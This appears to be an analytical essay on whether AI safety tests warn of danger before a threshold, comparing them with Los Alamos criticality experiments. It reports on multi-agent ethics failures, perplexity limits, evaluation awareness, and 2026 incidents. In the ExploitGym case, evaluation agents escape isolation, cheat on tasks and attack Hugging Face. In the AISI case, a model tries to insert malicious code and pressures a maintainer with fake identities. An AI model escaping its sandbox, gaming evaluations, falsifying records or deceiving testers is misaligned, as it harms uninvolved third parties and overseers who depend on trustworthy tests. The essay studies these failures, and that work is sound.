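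With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. Human raters also found a gap, scoring the teams' proposals 0.38 on average and the single agents' 0.72.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. Some agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and left them off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

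This is probably the clearest evidence against using premise 2 for safety. The same model behaved better when it had the whole brief. Testing each job separately might also have missed the problem, because a financial projection isn't unethical in itself.

However, the gap varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. It was mostly absent in two OpenAI models, although one scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format. Testing only single agents would not have shown which models and tasks had the problem.

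Groups can also persist in mistakes that their members could have corrected. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which agents, mostly built on small open-weight models, answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. They compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in the two sets, at 35 percent, but the agents persisted with a wrong view of the question in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones.

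That contrast is partly true by definition, because a group that abandons a wrong view is much more likely to succeed. The timing of the failures is more informative, because many appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers, and a test of each agent alone would have ended before then.

A group can also fail without giving any sign of it. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), wrong runs often finish without an error signal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

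Better models may not solve all of this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 runs and identified 14 kinds of failure. They concluded that even a group of capable members can fail badly if it is poorly organised. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 only partly fit this conclusion, since the newer model nearly closed the gap in two of three settings.

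### When dividing the work helps

Theorists disagree about teams of agents too. Some have proved that a single agent with the same information and budget should do at least as well as any team, while others have proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that the two sides make different assumptions and that a simple model can accommodate both.

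A single agent carries everything it has read and written into the next step, and its error rate tends to rise as this material grows. Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. A fresh agent starts without the accumulated material but has to rely on a summary that may leave something out, which is the handoff tax. Dividing the work helps if it reduces the attention tax by more than the handoff tax it adds.

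To compare the two, they take the negative logarithm of each probability of success, so that probabilities that would multiply become losses that add. Suppose a single agent's loss increases by a at every step, and a team switches to a fresh agent after every step, at a cost of h per handoff. If we ignore the length of the summaries, the extra losses over L steps are:

Single agent: a + 2a + … + (L − 1)a = aL(L − 1)/2

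Team: h(L − 1)

The team does better when L is greater than 2h/a. With a = 0.002 and h = 0.02, that means tasks of more than 20 steps. If the agent's accuracy doesn't suffer as material accumulates, a is zero and the team never does better.

Anchan and Sen then tested the approach on a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep a running balance through a list of transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number. They measured how a single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7 to 71 percent as the amount of material grew, and how much a single handoff hurt performance. From these measurements they calculated how often a single agent would succeed on longer lists, and how often a team would succeed if each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next.

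| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

This is a success for premise 2, since tests of one agent and one handoff predicted the behaviour of a chain of up to twenty agents. The researchers settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the prediction is not quite a forecast. Their estimate of the handoff tax is so uncertain that the true value could be zero, and they tested only one model on one task.

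The chain was also about as simple as an interaction between agents can be. Information flowed in one direction, every handoff was the same kind, and the losses were additive. It was therefore more like neutrons passing between two units than like the consultancy, where agents could argue with one another or stop replying.

### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is known for the view that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and engineers have to look for dangerous interactions as well as faulty parts.

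The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting sensor signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and sensors behaved normally. The software arguably failed by not ignoring the signal, but its written requirements did not mention the jolt. Component tests check a part against what its designers thought it had to do, so they tend to miss what the designers overlooked.

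*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists similar dangers for groups of agents. One agent's error may spread to the others, or agents may share information that was supposed to stay separate. The paper claims that single-agent tests cannot predict such effects. This is too strong as a general rule, given the results on the transaction lists, but it seems right for agents that can influence one another freely.

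Engineers also combine components to make systems safer. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators considered AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70 percent of hazards. A component that fails its own test can still make the whole system safer. Suppose a human researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70 percent. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of hazards, compared with 20 percent for the human alone.

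The 6 percent figure is calculated rather than measured, and it depends heavily on the human and the AI missing hazards independently. If the AI misses every hazard that the human misses, the pair still overlooks 20 percent, the same as the human alone. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to the AI uncritically. By the same calculation, if the human relaxed and spotted only half the hazards, the pair would miss 15 percent, which is still better than the original human working alone. The pair would do worse than that only if the human spotted fewer than a third of the hazards. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, which is better evidence than the calculation.

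Redundancy is less reliable when the second checker is another copy of the same model. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built on one model had more trouble recovering from mistakes than mixed teams, perhaps because their members shared blind spots. In an example from Anchan and Sen, many copies of a model vote, and each is wrong 5.5 percent of the time. The majority would almost never be wrong if the copies' errors were independent, but with a fairly modest correlation of 0.12, it could still be wrong up to 3.1 percent of the time, however many copies voted.

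Testers can look for shared errors by giving the human and the AI the same hazards separately and comparing which ones each misses. This component test helps predict how the two will perform together, as long as neither changes how the other works. To find out whether people become complacent, testers have to let them use the AI.

Redundancy doesn't answer Leveson's objection because a second check, though useful when the first checker has a lapse, doesn't help when both have the same mistaken idea of what to look for. A backup sensor in the lander's leg would have registered the same jolt. Shen and colleagues also found that simply adding reviewers to their AI teams did not close the ethics gap.

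### What tests of pairs and small groups can find

Testing two components together is an easy way to find many interactions. *TrinityGuard* (2026), a framework for protecting groups of agents, tests single agents, the channels between them, and whole runs. A test of one channel can show whether an agent notices an incomplete request, whether it accepts a false claim from another agent, and how much information it loses in a handoff. It can also reveal a loop between two components, as with the automatic email replies.

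Some effects need at least three agents. The consultancy teams bypassed objectors by leaving them off emails and carrying on with someone else, which an agent in a pair can't do. A pair also has no majority that could outvote a minority. But a small group may be enough to reveal these effects. Shen and colleagues varied their consultancies from 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how the agents were organised.

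Longer chains of agents can fail even if every pair passes its test. Agents may slightly alter a message when they relay it, and the changes may accumulate until the final instruction has little to do with the original. Testers can extrapolate from one handoff if the loss at each is steady, as it roughly was with the transaction lists, but they need to run the whole chain if an agent occasionally changes the meaning altogether.

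Effects can also change direction as a group grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development tasks, the amount of text each agent processed fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. A developer who had tried only teams of two, four and six would have seen only the decrease. Pitre and colleagues found something similar when they measured errors in debates. Going from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors, but the group suppressed correct minority answers more often, and the overall failure rate did not improve significantly.

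Other interactions appear only in the full system, such as a loop that runs through many components or a shared service that fails when all the components use it at once. Testers can't try every smaller combination to find them, because even twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes. They need some theory of which combinations matter. Running all twenty together avoids that choice, but it shows only the interactions that happen to occur during the test.

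## Whether AI tests give warning before a threshold

Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear piles in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. A neutron that enters a subcritical pile causes a disturbance that dies away. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea presented to them leads on average to less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical, so that a single idea could set off a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

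Turing left the question open and said that the passage was not a convincing argument. He gave no way of counting ideas and did not discuss how anyone would notice that a machine was getting close to the threshold. So he does not help much with premise 3, that a measurement shows how near a threshold is before anyone crosses it. AI developers would need a number that works like k to do that. The candidate that has attracted the most attention lately is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

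### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and the developers reward good results. To find out how well pretraining has worked, they give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

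log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Lower log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss, means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. In his view, a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and other techniques mostly make use of it. He published OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news summarises in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

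Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to limit how smart superintelligence becomes and to require safeguards before each step up. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

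Perplexity has some of the features that make k useful. It is a single number, developers can measure it before they release a model, and it averages over a very large number of small events. But it has no critical value. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, a range he extrapolated from recent progress, but no theory predicts that anything in particular happens there. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying of the new abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adding that developers may not be testing for them today.

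Fermi could predict when his pile would go critical, but Pachocki can say only that something important will probably happen soon. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. OpenAI learned of the link between 0.76 and mathematics afterwards.

Perplexity has a lower limit, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists not knowing this limit among the problems with his own idea. Knowing the limit would show how much prediction could still improve, but a model could become dangerous well before reaching it.

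### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used to show this. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

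| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

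Pretraining loss is poorly suited to safety testing. A low loss is a reason for concern, but a high one gives little reassurance, since reinforcement learning may add a great deal of capability afterwards. When someone puts a reflector beside a nuclear assembly, k rises and physicists can measure the effect, but pretraining loss does not change whatever developers do in the second stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so anyone watching only this number would have thought that little was happening.

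In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses. He studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used a linear regression to predict each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is about half the rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly if developers under a limit could improve their models only through the later stages of training. They would presumably put more effort into those stages, so the limit might slow progress by less than half.

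Developers could also manipulate the figure, whereas Fermi had no reason to want his neutron counts to come out low. Kaplan argues that a lab could make its loss worse without weakening its model. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that but might miss something subtler, and in some cases it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

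Comparing perplexity between labs is a lesser problem. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 2 on a word, but one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, the first has a loss of 2 per token and the second an average of 1. Labs can correct for this by measuring loss per character, or by having a third party test all their models on the same text.

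Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than some alternatives. One of their concerns bears on premise 3. While a limit is in force, developers can keep discovering better training methods without using them. If they then lift or break the limit, they can apply all those discoveries at once, and the next model may be far more capable than the last. The limit could therefore make AI cross the threshold more abruptly than it otherwise would.

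### A closer relative of k

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The research speed-up is the most like k because it involves feedback. Suppose one unit of AI progress makes researchers faster, which leads to r further units of progress. As with k, each round of progress is smaller than the last if r stays below 1 and larger if r stays above 1. Turing's question about the supercritical machine concerned the same kind of feedback, but with ideas instead of research results.

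Unlike perplexity, r has a natural threshold at 1, but nobody can infer r from the speed-up that a lab reports. Researchers who work twice as fast may find the remaining problems more than twice as hard, in which case progress would still slow. r may also change from one round to the next, whereas a neutron has the same chance of splitting a nucleus in every generation. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI would contribute to them. If so, developers would want to estimate r before then, and they would have to use their records of what AI contributed to each advance.

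Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with human cognition using a profile of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, instead of a single number. They would place each score on the distribution of human scores, and they stress that the faculties overlap and work together. A profile shows a system's weaknesses better than a single score does, but it makes a threshold harder to define. A model might become dangerous through a large gain in one faculty or small gains in several, and nobody has a theory of which combinations matter.

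### Extrapolating from small models

Even without a critical value, a measurement gives some warning if developers can predict it for a model they have not yet built. They usually do this with a scaling law. They train a series of small models by the same method, with increasing amounts of computing power C, and fit a curve to the losses:

L = c + aC^(−b)

Here c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and a and b describe how quickly the rest shrinks. The researchers then extend the curve to the size of the large model.

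Extrapolating from smaller models can be very accurate. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its performance on a set of 23 coding problems from models that used at most a thousandth. On another task, though, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have got the direction wrong.

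A scaling law applies to one method of training, but trends over time also reflect every change of method, and they can bend without warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the upper end of Pachocki's range, would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

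Some of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured it. The test text was a small sample of the company's own code, and recent models may train more heavily on code. The philosopher Toby Ord raised a concern of this kind. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture, which suggests that the choice of text is not the main explanation, though he did not use OpenAI's models.

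The trend in capability scores also changed, but at a different time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's perplexity was almost flat in that period, so someone tracking only perplexity would have missed the first acceleration. A smooth trend on either measure did not guarantee that it would stay smooth.

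### Sudden abilities

The most direct challenge to premise 3 came from a dispute in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testing a series of small models will give no warning before developers cross the threshold.

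Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules. One of these gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability:

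| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but in the right column it seems to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3 models improved smoothly on arithmetic as they got larger. Testers may also record an ability as absent when the model succeeds only rarely, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on most tests with a hundred questions.

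Giving partial credit is much like plotting the inverse of the neutron count, except that Fermi's group knew which value on their plot marked the critical point. A tester who gives partial credit can see a model improving at arithmetic without knowing how much it must improve to become useful or dangerous. If someone can do harm only with a completely correct answer, the relevant score is the one that counts only completely correct answers, and the jump in that score is real.

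Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. This gives Pachocki's proposal some support, because it suggests that loss predicts when abilities appear better than model size does. But researchers found each task's value by training models past it.

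Smooth trends on particular tasks may be less common than successful examples imply. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-analysed existing data on how well small models' results predict those of larger ones, and found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. The study covers ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous abilities, and a better method might predict results on some of the remaining tasks. Still, a developer can't assume that performance on a task will follow a predictable trend just because the model's overall loss does.

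Benchmarks are also informative only in the middle of their range. Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4. Two years after GPT-4, GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors and scores above roughly 93 are impossible without cheating. Near the bottom of the range, testers cannot tell a model that is close to succeeding from one that is nowhere near, which they would need to do to get an early warning.

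### From a few thousand tests to a billion uses

A threshold can also come from how often people use a model. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the behaviour would occur about three million times in a billion uses.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response, rather than only counting the bad responses. Most queries had a tiny probability, but a few had a much higher one, and the highest probability in a sample tended to rise as the sample grew. After a mathematical transformation, it rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers could therefore test a small sample and extend the line to forecast the highest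 probability in a much larger one. Engineers use a similar method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain the model power. This kind of forecasting is probably the closest AI equivalent of the physicists' inverse plot, since it can predict an event before it has happened in any test.

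However, the method has a narrower scope than the plot because it applies to one fixed model and assumes that the test queries are a fair sample of what users will ask. A determined attacker does not choose queries at random, and a new type of user or a new tool connected to the model could bring in queries unlike any in the sample.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. The equivalent assumption is safe for uranium, but it can be false for a model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

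In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary conversations. This is unfortunate because many of the most serious dangers involve agents.

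Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. This is better evidence than the remarks because it suggests that recognition affected the model's behaviour.

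These figures come from models more than a year old, and the problem seems to have grown since. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Evaluation awareness probably distorts tests of what a model tends to do more than tests of what it can do. A model can mislead testers about its conduct by behaving well when it recognises a test, but it can hide an ability only by deliberately doing badly. The AI Security Institute found no unprompted cases of such deliberate underperformance in its own tests. Tests may therefore still reveal a threshold in ability even when they miss one in behaviour.

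The signal in a subcritical experiment gets stronger as the assembly approaches criticality, but AI tests may become less reliable as developers get closer to the models they are most worried about. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to have new abilities and to be more aware of evaluation and training, and he expects the main current auditing methods to work less well on them.

### Telling in advance which trends will hold

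Quantities that change smoothly tend to be averages over very many small events. Pretraining loss, for example, is an average over tokens, and no single token affects it much. Success on a long task can change more abruptly because many things have to go right together, and an answer may not be useful to an attacker until its last error is gone. Behaviour that depends on recognising a situation could change more abruptly still, since a model may act differently once it notices a cue.

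Even an average is predictable only if the training method stays the same. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from small models trained in the same way, but the trend across its models over several years was unpredictable because the company kept changing how it trained them. Physicists don't have this problem because the way neutrons behave doesn't change.

Developers can test a trend by fitting the curve to their smaller models and checking how well it predicts the results of larger ones they have already trained. If the prediction fails, they should not trust the trend to predict a model they have yet to train. Success is weaker evidence than failure, particularly if the next model will involve a new training method, so the most useful check is whether the trend held the last time the method changed. Perplexity does badly on this check as a guide to overall capability, since it missed most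 of what reinforcement learning added.

Developers often act without knowing how close their models are to a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Planners similarly leave wider margins when they lack good data on a nuclear material.

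Pachocki's range gives labs an unusually clear opportunity to do better. OpenAI and others could write down now which abilities they expect at a log-perplexity of 0.70, how confident they are, and which tests would show those abilities. They could publish the results when a model reaches that level. Even inaccurate predictions would be useful, because they would show how little warning labs get from the number.

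## When the test itself causes harm

Premise 5 is that the test is harmless, because a test that gives warning of a threshold is not much use if running it causes the harm it was meant to prevent. Most subcritical experiments at Los Alamos were harmless, but two men died in tests that should have stayed subcritical. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

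### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The plutonium core that killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin was subcritical on its own. Both men were measuring how close it came to criticality as they put reflecting material around it.

On 21 August 1945 Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was building up a reflector piece by piece. The only other person there was a security guard at a desk three or four metres away. Daghlian dropped a piece onto the assembly, which went well past critical. He moved it off quickly, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died 25 days later. The guard's neutron dose was about a twenty-fifth of Daghlian's.

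Slotin's accident happened on 21 May 1946, when he was about to leave Los Alamos and was showing the procedure to Alvin Graves, who would take it over. Six other people were in the room. The experimenter had to lower a reflector towards the core without letting it close completely. The standard procedure used spacers to prevent that, but Slotin left them out and held the gap open with a screwdriver, a method nobody had approved. The screwdriver slipped, and the core was supercritical for about half a second before he threw the reflector off. He died nine days later.

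Slotin's neutron dose was about 1,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation). Graves was looking over Slotin's shoulder, and Slotin's body partly shielded him. He received 166 rad and survived after several weeks in hospital. Recorded doses for five of the others ranged from 7 to 51 rad.

Slotin had performed the test almost a dozen times. Fermi reportedly told him and others that they would be "dead within a year" if they kept doing it that way. Daghlian's death had not ended the practice either. According to Paxton, the laboratory moved its critical assemblies to a more remote site in April 1946, but staff kept handling the urgent ones themselves until Slotin's accident.

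An earlier warning came in June 1945, when physicists tested what would happen if enriched uranium got wet, a safety question for a weapon bound for the Pacific. They let the water in slowly, but the uranium went critical sooner than they expected. Wellerstein quotes the official history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, which records no ill effects except that one man lost a little hair. The same history says that criticality experiments seem so safe when they go well that they "lead to a feeling of overconfidence on the part of the experimenter", and it attributes Daghlian's death to overconfidence. The laboratory's health group was responsible only for making sure the men doing these experiments knew the dangers.

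A run of tests without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, twelve such tests in a row are compatible with an accident rate as high as 22 percent per test.

In both fatal accidents, the core went critical because of the material around it, without any change to the core itself.

### A quarter of a mile

After Slotin's accident, the laboratory banned hand operation and rushed to build a remote-control facility, which opened in 1947. Operators ran the assemblies from a control room a quarter of a mile away, and everyone else stayed at least that far away. Raemer Schreiber, who had been in the room with Slotin, designed remote-control equipment.

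Accidents still happened. One assembly, Lady Godiva, produced about 1,000 deliberate bursts beyond prompt criticality, the point where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. Two of the bursts went past the safe limit, and the second warped the uranium parts too badly to reuse. Paxton counts six other times an assembly reached prompt criticality unintentionally. The group nevertheless received an award for 25 years without a disabling injury.

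Distance even allowed Los Alamos staff to cause a runaway reaction on purpose. During the Rover programme, they destroyed a rocket reactor in Nevada this way to check their calculations of how much energy such an accident would release.

Once the laboratory assumed that some tests would go wrong and kept people far enough away, premise 5 was close to true for people but not for equipment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

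In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent had to exploit to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work without internet access or contact with one another.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

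Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

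Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, argues that an evaluation of this kind can turn from a measurement into a search by the agent for any route to the goal. Unlike ordinary software, an agent that fails a test may change its strategy and try again.

OpenAI had, in effect, set up tens of thousands of separate component tests. Some of the agents made contact with each other, which turned their separate tests into a large-group test that nobody had designed. They divided up the work and took on one another's goals. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of 533 agents in contact before the attack soon joined it.

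The evaluation also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had left them off to measure the models' full abilities. Testers have a good reason to do this, since a safeguard can hide the ability they are looking for. But Lu points out that relaxing safeguards to observe the behaviour they suppress also creates risks. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100, so the test was apparently much more dangerous than the product would have been.

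OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion. One of its teams had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the team's observation was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors after it knew what had happened.

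The independent investigation covered less than readers might infer from its headline figures. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

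Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read in the time available, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught several errors in its work and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Their data also missed a little of the activity, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small ways that the researchers could spot. These problems cast little doubt on the scale of the incident, but the account of what the agents were thinking is less certain.

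### The test at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. It was testing seven models on a challenge in which an agent had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

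In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone.

These agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because the institute had deliberately given them access so that they would have what a human attacker has. It had also turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It wrongly assumed that the agents would use the internet only for things like downloading tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This is much like the overconfidence at Los Alamos, where past safe tests made the next one look safe.

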